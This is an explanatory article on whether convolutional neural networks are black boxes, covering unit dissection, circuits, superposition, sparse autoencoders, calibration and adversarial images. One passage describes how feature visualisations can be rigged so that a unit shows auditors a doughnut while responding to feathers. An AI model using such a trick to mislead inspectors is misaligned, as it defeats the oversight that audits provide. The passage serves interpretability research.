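# Convolutional neural networks as black boxes, and whether interpretability costs accuracy

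## What is a convolutional neural network, and why is it called a black box?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that classifies images by passing small grids of weights over them, layer after layer, to produce a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Programmers choose the arrangement of the layers, but a training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them on labelled example images. CNNs became the standard tool of computer vision after 2012, when one won the annual contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to Stanford CS231n's 2016 course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, the winner's five highest-scoring labels did not include the correct one for 16% of the images, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

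In machine learning, a black box is a model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow, either because the model is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Critics have long applied the term to CNNs. Many of them add that a network simple enough for people to follow will classify fewer images correctly. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy exists and how large it is.

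Since about 2021, transformers, which relate every patch of an image to every other patch, have displaced CNNs in much of computer vision. CNNs can learn from fewer images than transformers can, and *X-Distill* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason they are still used in medical diagnostics and manufacturing quality control. *MedNeXt-v2* (Roy, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes CNNs as central to the best methods for outlining organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans. *DINOv3* (2025) includes a family of CNNs, trained to imitate a very large transformer, for devices with little computing power.

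### From pixels to scores

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A CNN's basic operation is to lay a much smaller grid of weights, called a filter, over one corner of the image, multiply each weight by the value of the pixel beneath it, and add up the products. The network then moves the filter one pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered every position. The sums, arranged by filter position, form a new grid called a feature map.

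The example below is small enough to work by hand. The image is 6 by 6 pixels, black (0) except for a brighter vertical bar (4) that stops short of the bottom. The filter is 3 by 3.

```
Image              Filter
0 0 4 4 0 0        -1  0  1
0 0 4 4 0 0        -1  0  1
0 0 4 4 0 0        -1  0  1
0 0 4 4 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
```

With the filter in the top left corner, each of its rows covers the pixels 0, 0 and 4, and contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 4) = 4. Three rows give 12. Two steps to the right, each row covers 4, 4 and 0 and contributes −4, which gives −12. There are four positions across and four down, so the feature map has 16 numbers:

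```
Feature map          After ReLU       After pooling
12  12 -12 -12       12 12  0  0      12  0
12  12 -12 -12       12 12  0  0       8  0
 8   8  -8  -8        8  8  0  0
 4   4  -4  -4        4  4  0  0
```

Positive numbers mark places where the image goes from dark to bright, reading left to right, and negative numbers mark the reverse. The next step, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. A CNN needs a step like this, which is not a weighted sum, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Without such a step, a stack of convolutional layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not. Max pooling then keeps only the largest number in each two-by-two block. The four remaining numbers show that there is a dark-to-bright edge in the left half of the image, stronger towards the top, but no longer show which column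 it was in.

A colour image has three grids, for red, green and blue, and each filter applied to it has weights for all three. A layer contains many filters, and each produces its own feature map. Every filter in the next layer runs across all these maps at once, so later layers can combine edges into corners and textures, and those into larger patterns. Stanford CS231n describes first-layer filters that respond to edges or blotches of colour, and filters in higher layers that respond to honeycomb or wheel-like patterns.

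Using the same filter at every position also reduces the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers of a model). The first layer of AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, has 34,944 parameters. It would have had 105,705,600 if each position had its own weights.

At the end of the network come one or more fully connected layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of every number in the layer before. The last of them produces one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people usually read as probabilities:

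p(class i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is the score of class i and the sum runs over all classes. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The total is one whatever the image, so a photograph of a teapot also comes out as some mixture of cat, dog and fox.

A person chose the filter in the worked example to pick out an edge, but a CNN learns its filters during training. The training algorithm starts with mostly random weights, compares the network's output with the correct label, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of images.

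### The scale of a real network

VGG-16 is a good example because its design is regular and researchers have used it in many interpretability studies. Simonyan and Zisserman described it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). It has 13 convolutional layers, all with 3×3 filters, and three fully connected layers. Its input is a 224×224-pixel colour image.

| Part of the network | Layers | Size of each map after pooling | Weights |
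| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block 1 | 2 convolutional, 64 filters each | 112 × 112 | 38,592 |
| Block 2 | 2 convolutional, 128 filters each | 56 × 56 | 221,184 |
| Block 3 | 3 convolutional, 256 filters each | 28 × 28 | 1,474,560 |
| Block 4 | 3 convolutional, 512 filters each | 14 × 14 | 5,898,240 |
| Block 5 | 3 convolutional, 512 filters each | 7 × 7 | 7,077,888 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 outputs | none | 102,760,448 |
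| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 outputs | none | 16,777,216 |
| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 outputs | none | 4,096,000 |

Each filter and each output also has a bias, a constant added to its sum. Including biases, VGG-16 has 138,357,544 parameters. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) confirms this count against a downloaded copy of the network. Nearly three-quarters of the parameters are in the first fully connected layer. VGG-16 performs about 15.5 billion multiplications to classify one image.

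Simonyan and Zisserman trained and tested VGG-16 on the 2012 ImageNet contest data, which has 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring label is correct. (The contest itself ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the five highest-scoring.) VGG-16 had a top-1 accuracy of 75.2% on the validation images (an error of 24.8%) when they averaged its outputs over three rescaled copies of each image.

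### The complaint

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) open *Grad-CAM* by saying that CNNs are hard to interpret because they do not decompose into intuitive and understandable components. They write that CNNs fail "without warning or explanation", leaving the user with an incoherent output. They add that accuracy typically trades off against simplicity or interpretability.

These three claims need separate evidence. The claim that a CNN cannot be broken into understandable parts is about the inside of a single network. The claim that CNNs fail without warning is about their behaviour, and a network that nobody can take apart might still give low confidence scores to the images it gets wrong. The claimed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is about whole families of models, and it could be false even if every CNN now in use were opaque.

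Selvaraju and colleagues attribute the problem to a change in how engineers build vision systems. Rule-based expert systems were easy to interpret but not very accurate or robust. Engineers later built pipelines of hand-designed stages, in which one stage might find outlines, the next might group them into parts, and another might compare the parts with a catalogue. Each stage has an intuitive explanation because an engineer designed it for a particular task. End-to-end training instead adjusts all the layers together to reduce the error of the final answer, without requiring any layer to perform a task that a person could name. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that the network gains accuracy in exchange, through tighter integration and greater abstraction, meaning more layers. They cite residual networks, a newer type of CNN that they describe as more than 200 layers deep.

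VGG supports the claim that adding layers improves accuracy. With training and test images at one fixed scale, Simonyan and Zisserman measured a top-1 error of 29.6% for a version with 11 layers and 27.0% for the version with 16. It is much less clear that the deeper network is less interpretable. The 11-layer version already has 133 million parameters, far more than a person can follow. When a model is that complex, adding layers may improve its accuracy without making it any harder to understand.

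The same paper gives three reasons to want transparency, depending on how well the system performs compared with people. When AI is much weaker than people, as it was in 2016 at answering free-form questions about pictures, explanations help researchers see how it fails. When it is about equal to people and reliable enough to deploy, they help users trust it to the right degree. When it is much stronger, as in chess or Go, explanations from the machine could teach people to make better decisions. That kind of teaching requires an explanation that is true to what the machine computes, though a rough one may be good enough for finding faults.

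### What "transparent" can mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) tried to define "interpretable", a word people already used widely and carelessly. The paper distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent, and a CNN is more transparent in some of them than in others.

*Simulatability* is the strictest. A model has it if a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that the range of reasonable times spans only a few orders of magnitude. VGG-16 is outside any such range, since a single image would take about 490 years at one multiplication per second, day and night. The worked example above, with 144 multiplications, is well inside it. The obstacle to simulatability is therefore the size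 of the networks people actually use, rather than convolution itself.

*Decomposability* requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A CNN's inputs meet this requirement, since a pixel is just the brightness of a point. Lipton counts this in favour of deep networks, because linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to approach the same accuracy, and people may not be able to interpret those inputs. The individual calculations also meet the requirement, since they are multiplications, additions and a cut-off at zero. The parameters are harder to explain, because a weight in the fifth block of VGG-16 multiplies a number from one of 512 feature maps, and what that number represents depends on all the weights in earlier layers. Trained filters may still respond to things people can name, but this has to be tested by experiment.

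*Algorithmic transparency* is about the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians know the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found nothing comparable for deep learning. Its methods work well in practice, but there is no guarantee that they will work on a new problem. For example, when Simonyan and Zisserman trained VGG, they knew that a bad choice of starting weights could stall learning, so they trained the 11-layer network first and copied some of its layers into the deeper ones. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, by a factor of ten whenever accuracy on the validation images stopped improving. They found only after submitting the paper that a known recipe for random starting weights made the copying unnecessary.

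On these definitions a large CNN is opaque, although its inputs are partly interpretable. But Lipton mainly criticized the habit of treating other kinds of model as inherently transparent. A linear model with a very large number of inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can all be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a small linear model can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who saw only that weight could confidently draw the wrong conclusion.

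Humans don't meet the standard either. Lipton writes that they "exhibit none of these forms of transparency". A radiologist can explain a diagnosis after the fact, but this isn't transparency, because the process that produces the explanation may be distinct from the one that produced the diagnosis. This weakens one popular form of the complaint, that a CNN is a black box and the expert it might replace is not.

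### Explaining a black box, or building something else

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for two kinds of model. The first is a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep learning models usually are. The second is a proprietary model, such as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Disclosing a proprietary model would let people understand it if it were simple, but VGG-16 is still a black box of the first kind even though anyone can download its 138 million parameters. A CNN that a company sells without publishing its weights is a black box in both senses.

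There are two ways to deal with a model that is too complicated to understand. One is post-hoc explanation, in which the network is trained as usual and a separate method is then used to explain its output. The explanation may be a sentence, a set of similar training examples, or a heat map that marks the image regions that mattered for the output. Grad-CAM, for example, computes a heat map from the gradients of a trained network. Lipton notes that post-hoc explanation is attractive because it does not require giving up predictive performance, but warns that an explanation can be plausible and still misleading.

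Rudin argues that every explanation of a black-box model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, users cannot tell which 10% of cases to distrust. The argument is strongest against explanations that are themselves models, built to imitate the original's predictions. A heat map makes no predictions, so its faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what the network computes, must be tested differently.

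The other approach is to use an inherently interpretable model, whose explanation is part of the calculation that produces its answer. Rudin's example for images is a network that compares parts of a new photograph with stored parts of training photographs, then adds up the weighted similarities to reach its answer. That sum is also the explanation, so the explanation is faithful to the calculation. Rudin admits that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability, and places models on a spectrum from fully transparent to only lightly constrained by their designer.

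A post-hoc method does not change the network, so it cannot reduce its accuracy, but the explanation may not be faithful to what the network computes. An inherently interpretable design faithfully shows part of its own calculation, though it may be less accurate. Rudin calls the idea that this trade-off is necessary a myth, and argues that interpretable designs often lose no accuracy.

### How to measure the cost

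Testing whether interpretability reduces accuracy requires comparing the interpretable model with an ordinary CNN that has the same backbone and training data. The backbone is the stack of convolutional layers that turns an image into features, before the final classification step. If both networks share it, a difference in accuracy may reflect the interpretable part. Rudin objects to comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and concluding that interpretable models are less accurate.

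Selvaraju and colleagues report one such comparison. An earlier heat-map method required engineers to replace the fully connected layers of VGG-16 with a simpler ending and retrain the network. Top-1 error on ImageNet rose by about three percentage points, from 30.38% to 33.40%. The cause is uncertain because the change also removed most of the network's parameters. Stanford CS231n also mentions later findings that such layers can be removed without any loss of performance. If so, the increase would reflect how this particular network was rebuilt and trained.

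Measured accuracy also depends on how a network is tested. The unmodified VGG-16 has an error of 30.38% in this comparison, but Simonyan and Zisserman, who averaged its outputs over several rescaled copies of each image, reported 24.8%. This gap is larger than the accuracy apparently lost to interpretability, so an accuracy figure from another paper is a poor baseline even when the network has the same name.

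Much of the work on interpretable CNNs uses image collections that are smaller than ImageNet and whose classes differ only in detail. CUB-200-2011, from the California Institute of Technology and the University of California, San Diego, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. It suits interpretability research unusually well because its makers also recorded the location of each bird's parts and attributes such as wing colour and bill shape. Stanford Cars has 16,185 photographs of 196 classes of car, most of them defined by make, model and year. The standard CUB test set has 5,794 images, so one percentage point of accuracy is about 58 photographs. If a network classifies 80% of them correctly, the standard error from the choice of test images alone is about half a percentage point, so a gap of that size between two networks is weak evidence that either is better.

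## Can a trained CNN be taken apart into parts a person can understand?

A person can understand a weight deep inside a CNN only if the feature map it multiplies represents something. Researchers check this by studying the network one unit at a time. A unit, which many papers call a neuron or a channel, is one filter together with the feature map it produces. Its activations are the values in that map, with higher values indicating a stronger response.

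### What does a unit respond to?

The simplest method is to run many photographs through the network and pick out those that activate a unit most strongly. This can mislead, because a photograph contains many things at once. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues studied a unit in InceptionV1, a 2014 CNN from Google also known as GoogLeNet. Many of the photographs that activated the unit most strongly were of clocks, but further tests indicated that it responds to curves.

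Feature visualisation avoids this problem by making an image specially for the unit. The procedure starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, and changes every pixel in the direction that raises it:

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

where x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation and η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions the image shows a pattern that excites the unit strongly. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but it changes the weights and leaves the images alone.

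For the earlier edge filter, whose rows are all −1, 0, 1, the derivative at each pixel is the weight that multiplies it. Each step therefore darkens the left column and brightens the right one, producing a dark-to-bright edge. The middle column keeps its original noise because its weights are zero. Researchers usually add constraints that favour natural-looking images, which makes the results easier to read.

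In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a unit in a deeper layer of InceptionV1. The photographs that activated it all showed dogs' heads, but it could have been responding to snouts or to a kind of fur found only on heads. The visualisation of the unit contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, which suggests that it was responding to the whole head.

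### Scoring units against named concepts

Someone still has to look at such an image and decide what it shows. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a score. They assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled most of the content pixel by pixel, with 1,197 concepts that included colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. For each unit they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. They enlarged the feature map to the size of the image, marked the pixels above that level, and compared the marked pixels with those that carried each label:

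IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a unit marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 150, and 50 pixels are in both groups, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues gave each unit the label of its best-matching concept and counted it as a detector if the score was above 0.04. They scored each layer by the number of different concepts its units detected.

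The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share only about 8% of their area. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, reports that moving the threshold changes the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

A unit with a low score can still be a good detector. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, such as runways and kitchens. One unit scored only 0.09 for aeroplanes, but a simple cut-off on its activation distinguished ImageNet's aeroplanes from its other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The training labels named only scenes, so none was "aeroplane". The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched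 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

The 2017 study also used paid raters, who looked at the image regions that activated each unit of a scene-trained AlexNet most strongly and judged whether a phrase written by an earlier rater described them. They accepted the phrase for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, and for 882 of 1,376 units (64%) across all five convolutional layers. For the last-layer units that passed this test, raters found 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of the human ones. These judgements cover only each unit's strongest responses, and a unit may also respond more weakly to other things.

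### What happens when the axes are rotated?

A sceptic could reply that people will find a meaning in almost anything. An earlier study had in fact found random mixtures of units to be as interpretable as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues tested this by treating the 256 activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer as coordinates in a 256-dimensional space and rotating the axes at random. With only two units, one for lamps and one for stairs, a rotation of 45 degrees would replace them with two mixtures:

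- 0.71 × (lamps − stairs)
- 0.71 × (lamps + stairs)

Rotating the axes loses no information, since a later layer can rotate them back. But the number of different concepts the units detected fell by 80%. The original units therefore match human concepts far more often than arbitrary mixtures of units do, so their meanings are not just imposed by the observer.

The rotation did not harm classification. With a reverse rotation added, the rotated network gives exactly the same answers as the original. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the layers above the rotated one from scratch, and accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. A network can therefore lose most of its nameable units and remain almost as accurate. The experiment does not show whether, among the networks engineers actually train, the more accurate ones have clearer units.

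### Does the network use these units?

A unit might match a concept without affecting the network's answers. In earlier experiments, researchers removed units and measured how performance changed, and the results suggested that highly selective units could even be harmful. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that such units are crucial for recognising particular classes, which averaging over all classes can hide.

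In a VGG-16 studied by Bau and colleagues (2020), the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting these four of the 512 units to zero cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units cut it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scene classes barely moved, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The other classes showed the same pattern, so the classifier uses units that a person can name.

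### Reading the weights between units

A person who knows what two connected units respond to can interpret the weights between them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call a group of units and the weights that link them a circuit. They traced several circuits in InceptionV1.

One of these detects cars. A unit in a middle layer has strong connections from earlier units that respond to windows and to wheels. Each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The weights from the window unit are positive towards the top of the grid and those from the wheel unit are positive towards the bottom, so the car unit responds most strongly to windows above wheels. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) notes that the car unit's three strongest inputs from the preceding layer respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. These few weights meet Lipton's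 demand for an intuitive explanation of each parameter, because a positive weight at the bottom of the wheel unit's grid means that a wheel there is evidence of a car.

The best-tested circuit detects curves. Ten units in InceptionV1 respond to curves about 60 pixels in radius, each unit to a different orientation. Their main inputs are simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights from a simple detector to a later one of the same orientation form an arc of positive numbers, so the later unit responds when short pieces of curve line up along that arc. Weights from detectors of the opposite orientation are negative.

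Cammarata and colleagues checked this account in several ways. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and most of the images that strongly activated the unit were ones labelled as curves. Drawings of curves raised the unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one unit's response faded as its neighbour's grew. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then wrote a set of weights by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and got artificial units that behaved much like the learned ones. This would have been hard to do if their account were badly wrong.

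Even for this unit, curves and imperfect curves make up only 55% of the expected activation, which weights each response by its strength and frequency. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to noisy images and to faint curves missed in the hand-labelling. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

InceptionV1 has about 10,000 units. In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of them "quite well", including about 80% of the units in the early layers. These are the researchers' own judgements, and they studied few of the units as closely as the curve detectors. Olah added that nobody understood any non-trivial neural network, and challenged the field to produce a full account of InceptionV1.

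### Units with several meanings

CNNs are hard to take apart partly because many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share some subtle feature, and found that the unit responds separately to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts. Such units make weights hard to interpret, because a weight connecting two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relationships.

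The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several of them. Two units, A and B, are enough to show how three concepts can share two dimensions. Suppose that A responds to cats, B responds to dogs, and both respond to cars. The next layer can recover all three concepts using only weighted sums, a bias and ReLU:

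| Image shows | A | B | Cat: ReLU(A − B) | Dog: ReLU(B − A) | Car: ReLU(A + B − 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scheme works unless cats and dogs appear together, in which case it reports a car. Someone who studied only unit A would find that it responds to cats and cars, and might look in vain for a connection between them.

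In a layer with n units, only n directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A layer with hundreds of units can therefore represent many more concepts than it has units, with little interference as long as few of those concepts occur in the same image. Olah and colleagues found what looks like superposition in the layer just after the car detector. That layer has no unit devoted to cars, and the car signal is spread over units that mainly respond to dogs.

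Researchers disagree about how common clear units are. After thousands of hours of study, Olah and colleagues concluded that units are typically understandable, and that when they are not, other directions in the space of activations are. *ESSI* (2026), a paper on searching for concepts in a vision model, calls the readable early units of InceptionV1 "the exception, not the norm". These positions are closer than they sound, because a network could have few clear units and many clear directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that clear and unclear units can exist in the same layer, perhaps because the network gives its most important or frequent features their own units.

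### Can feature visualisations mislead?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that feature visualisations can be faked. They took an InceptionV1 with one unit, F, that responds to feathers and another, D, that responds to doughnuts. They then added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during feature visualisation. A new unit, A, combines them, with k standing for a very large number:

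A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

Researchers added a classifier to a network to distinguish photographs from the images generated during feature visualisation, and used its output to switch how a unit behaves. The unit responds to photographs as a feather unit would, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut. When the researchers altered every unit in the last layer this way, ImageNet accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7% because the classifier made occasional mistakes. With a different method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, produce nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy.

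Few networks will contain such a trap, though a company could use one to deceive an auditor. More worryingly, Geirhos and colleagues report that in ordinary networks, visualisations take largely different paths through the network than photographs do. If a visualisation of a "cat" unit really showed what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. They also proved that feature visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable only for someone who already knows a good deal about the network.

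Olah and colleagues had argued that feature visualisation establishes a causal link, since everything in the image is there because it raised the activation. That is true of the synthetic image, but the link may not hold for photographs. The criticism does not apply to Network Dissection or the ski-resort experiment, which used only natural images. It is also less serious for the curve detectors, which passed several other tests, than for units named mainly from a visualisation.

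### Separating the mixture

Sparse autoencoders have been the most popular remedy for polysemantic units since about 2023. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on activations recorded from one layer of a larger network, which stays unchanged. An encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, each a candidate feature, and a decoder approximately reconstructs the original activations from that list. Training penalises reconstruction errors and either penalises or limits the number of nonzero entries.

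In the toy case above, the activations (1, 1) could mean "cat and dog" or "car". A sparse autoencoder with an entry for each concept would favour "car" because it uses one entry instead of two. That is the right choice if cars are common in the data and cats and dogs rarely appear together. By favouring sparsity, the method makes an assumption about the world.

Sparse autoencoders have found features in InceptionV1 that the study of single units missed. The known curve detectors left gaps in the range of orientations they covered. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found additional curve detectors that fill such gaps, and also separated some polysemantic units into purer features. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the approach to five later layers, which are divided into parallel branches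 with filters of different sizes. Bozoukov found examples in each layer of related features grouped in the same branch.

Recent work is more cautious about what counts as evidence. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the method to an aircraft classifier, warns that a feature may have no influence on the model's output even when the photographs that activate it most strongly all look alike. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) tests features by intervening on them. The researchers give a vision model a blank white image, artificially switch on one feature, and ask a connected language model to describe what it "sees". The description then reflects what the feature causes rather than which photographs happen to contain it.

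The features also may not be the network's own parts. According to the title of a paper by Paulo and Belrose, cited in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026), sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If this holds for CNNs too, another training run might divide the same layer into different features.

### From parts to a whole decision

Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, define decomposability as understanding a model through components such as neurons, layers and blocks. InceptionV1 partly meets that definition, so Selvaraju and colleagues' claim that CNNs do not decompose into understandable components is too strong for parts of this kind. InceptionV1 fails Lipton's stricter definition, which covers every parameter, because even its curve detectors have many small weights whose role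 Olah and colleagues could not explain.

A list of a CNN's parts doesn't fully explain why it gave a particular photograph a particular label. The snow, mountain, house and tree units show what evidence the network generally uses to recognize ski resorts. But when Bau and colleagues kept only the 20 most important units in the layer and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts fell from 81.4% to 77.7%. The removed units therefore decide some cases, and the list doesn't show which cases those are.

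Tracing the connections as well makes the account longer. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes a method that removes the connections in AlexNet that contribute least to a given category. For the typical category, 5% of the connections were enough to keep 85% of the full network's score on a measure of how well the remaining circuit can replace the original. But 5% of AlexNet's connections is still many thousands, too many for a person to follow.

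In *MonoQPM*, which presents a method for splitting the polysemantic features of an interpretable classifier, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders and similar techniques cannot explain a black-box model's whole prediction. In most uses, the network still computes with the original mixed features, not the separated ones. Researchers can make it use the separated features instead, but Norrenbrock and colleagues note that its performance then drops noticeably.

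## Do CNNs fail without warning?

Selvaraju and colleagues combine two complaints when they write that CNNs fail "without warning or explanation". A warning is a sign that a particular answer may be wrong, while an explanation is a reason for the answer. A radiologist can act on a warning without an explanation, for instance by rechecking every scan with a low CNN score.

In this field, a network's confidence usually means its highest softmax score. This score can serve as a warning if it tends to be lower when the network's answer is wrong.

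### When is a softmax score a probability?

Softmax scores are positive and add up to one, but so do the shares of a household budget. A better reason to read them as probabilities is the way CNNs learn. Training usually minimises the log loss, −log p, where p is the score of the correct label. Suppose that 70% of the images that look a certain way show cats and the rest show foxes. If a network gives "cat" the score p for all of them, its average loss is

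−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p is 0.7. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, note that with unlimited data, a network that minimised this loss would have scores that match the true frequencies.

Real training sets are limited, and a network with millions of parameters can fit their images almost individually. The loss on an image with one label is smallest when the score for that label is 1. Even after a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can therefore still reduce the loss by raising the scores. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed the effect of this in a 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to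 27%, but its log loss on them got worse because its probabilities became less reliable.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the test images into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of images:

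ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here is an invented example with 100 test images:

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 70 | 0.95 | 56 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.105 |

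The ECE is 11.5%. This network is overconfident, mostly in the top bin, where a user would expect three or four errors but gets 14.

A low ECE does not guarantee useful warnings. The network in the example is right 74% of the time, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.74, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use those scores to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to ranking methods by ECE, which also depends on how researchers choose the bins. They prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. It gets worse both when the probabilities are miscalibrated and when they fail to separate one case from another.

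### From overconfident to underconfident

Guo and colleagues found that the CNNs of 2017 were badly calibrated, although a small, older type of CNN had an average confidence close to its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, 5.5% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet, and 9.2% for a 50-layer network on the CUB bird photographs. Calibration got worse as networks became deeper and wider, and as engineers used less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these changes caused the problem, but their results suggested that engineers were making networks more accurate and their confidence less reliable.

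Later studies found no such general rule. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families and found several recent families that were both accurate and well calibrated. One of these, BiT, consists of residual CNNs first trained on very large image collections. The best-calibrated families, however, did not use convolution.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that CNNs can now be underconfident instead. ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows design ideas from transformers, classified 86.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly but had an ECE of 9.4% because its confidence was too low. Underconfidence causes false alarms rather than missed warnings, which is usually the safer mistake. On four collections of medical images, CNNs were better calibrated than transformers. Ordinary CNNs trained in the older way remain overconfident. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under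 Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports an ECE of 3.5% to 4.6% for four of them on CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR-100. Since CNNs err in both directions, the cause is more likely to be how engineers build and train them than convolution itself.

### Confident errors on altered images

Calibration is an average over test images, so a well-calibrated network can still be certain and wrong about a particular image. Selvaraju and colleagues demonstrated this with a photograph of a dog and a cat. VGG-16 gave "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of 0.40 and "tiger cat" 0.1. After they changed the pixels by amounts too small to see, it gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰. The network's confidence was no warning of this error, because it was higher for the wrong answer than for the right one.

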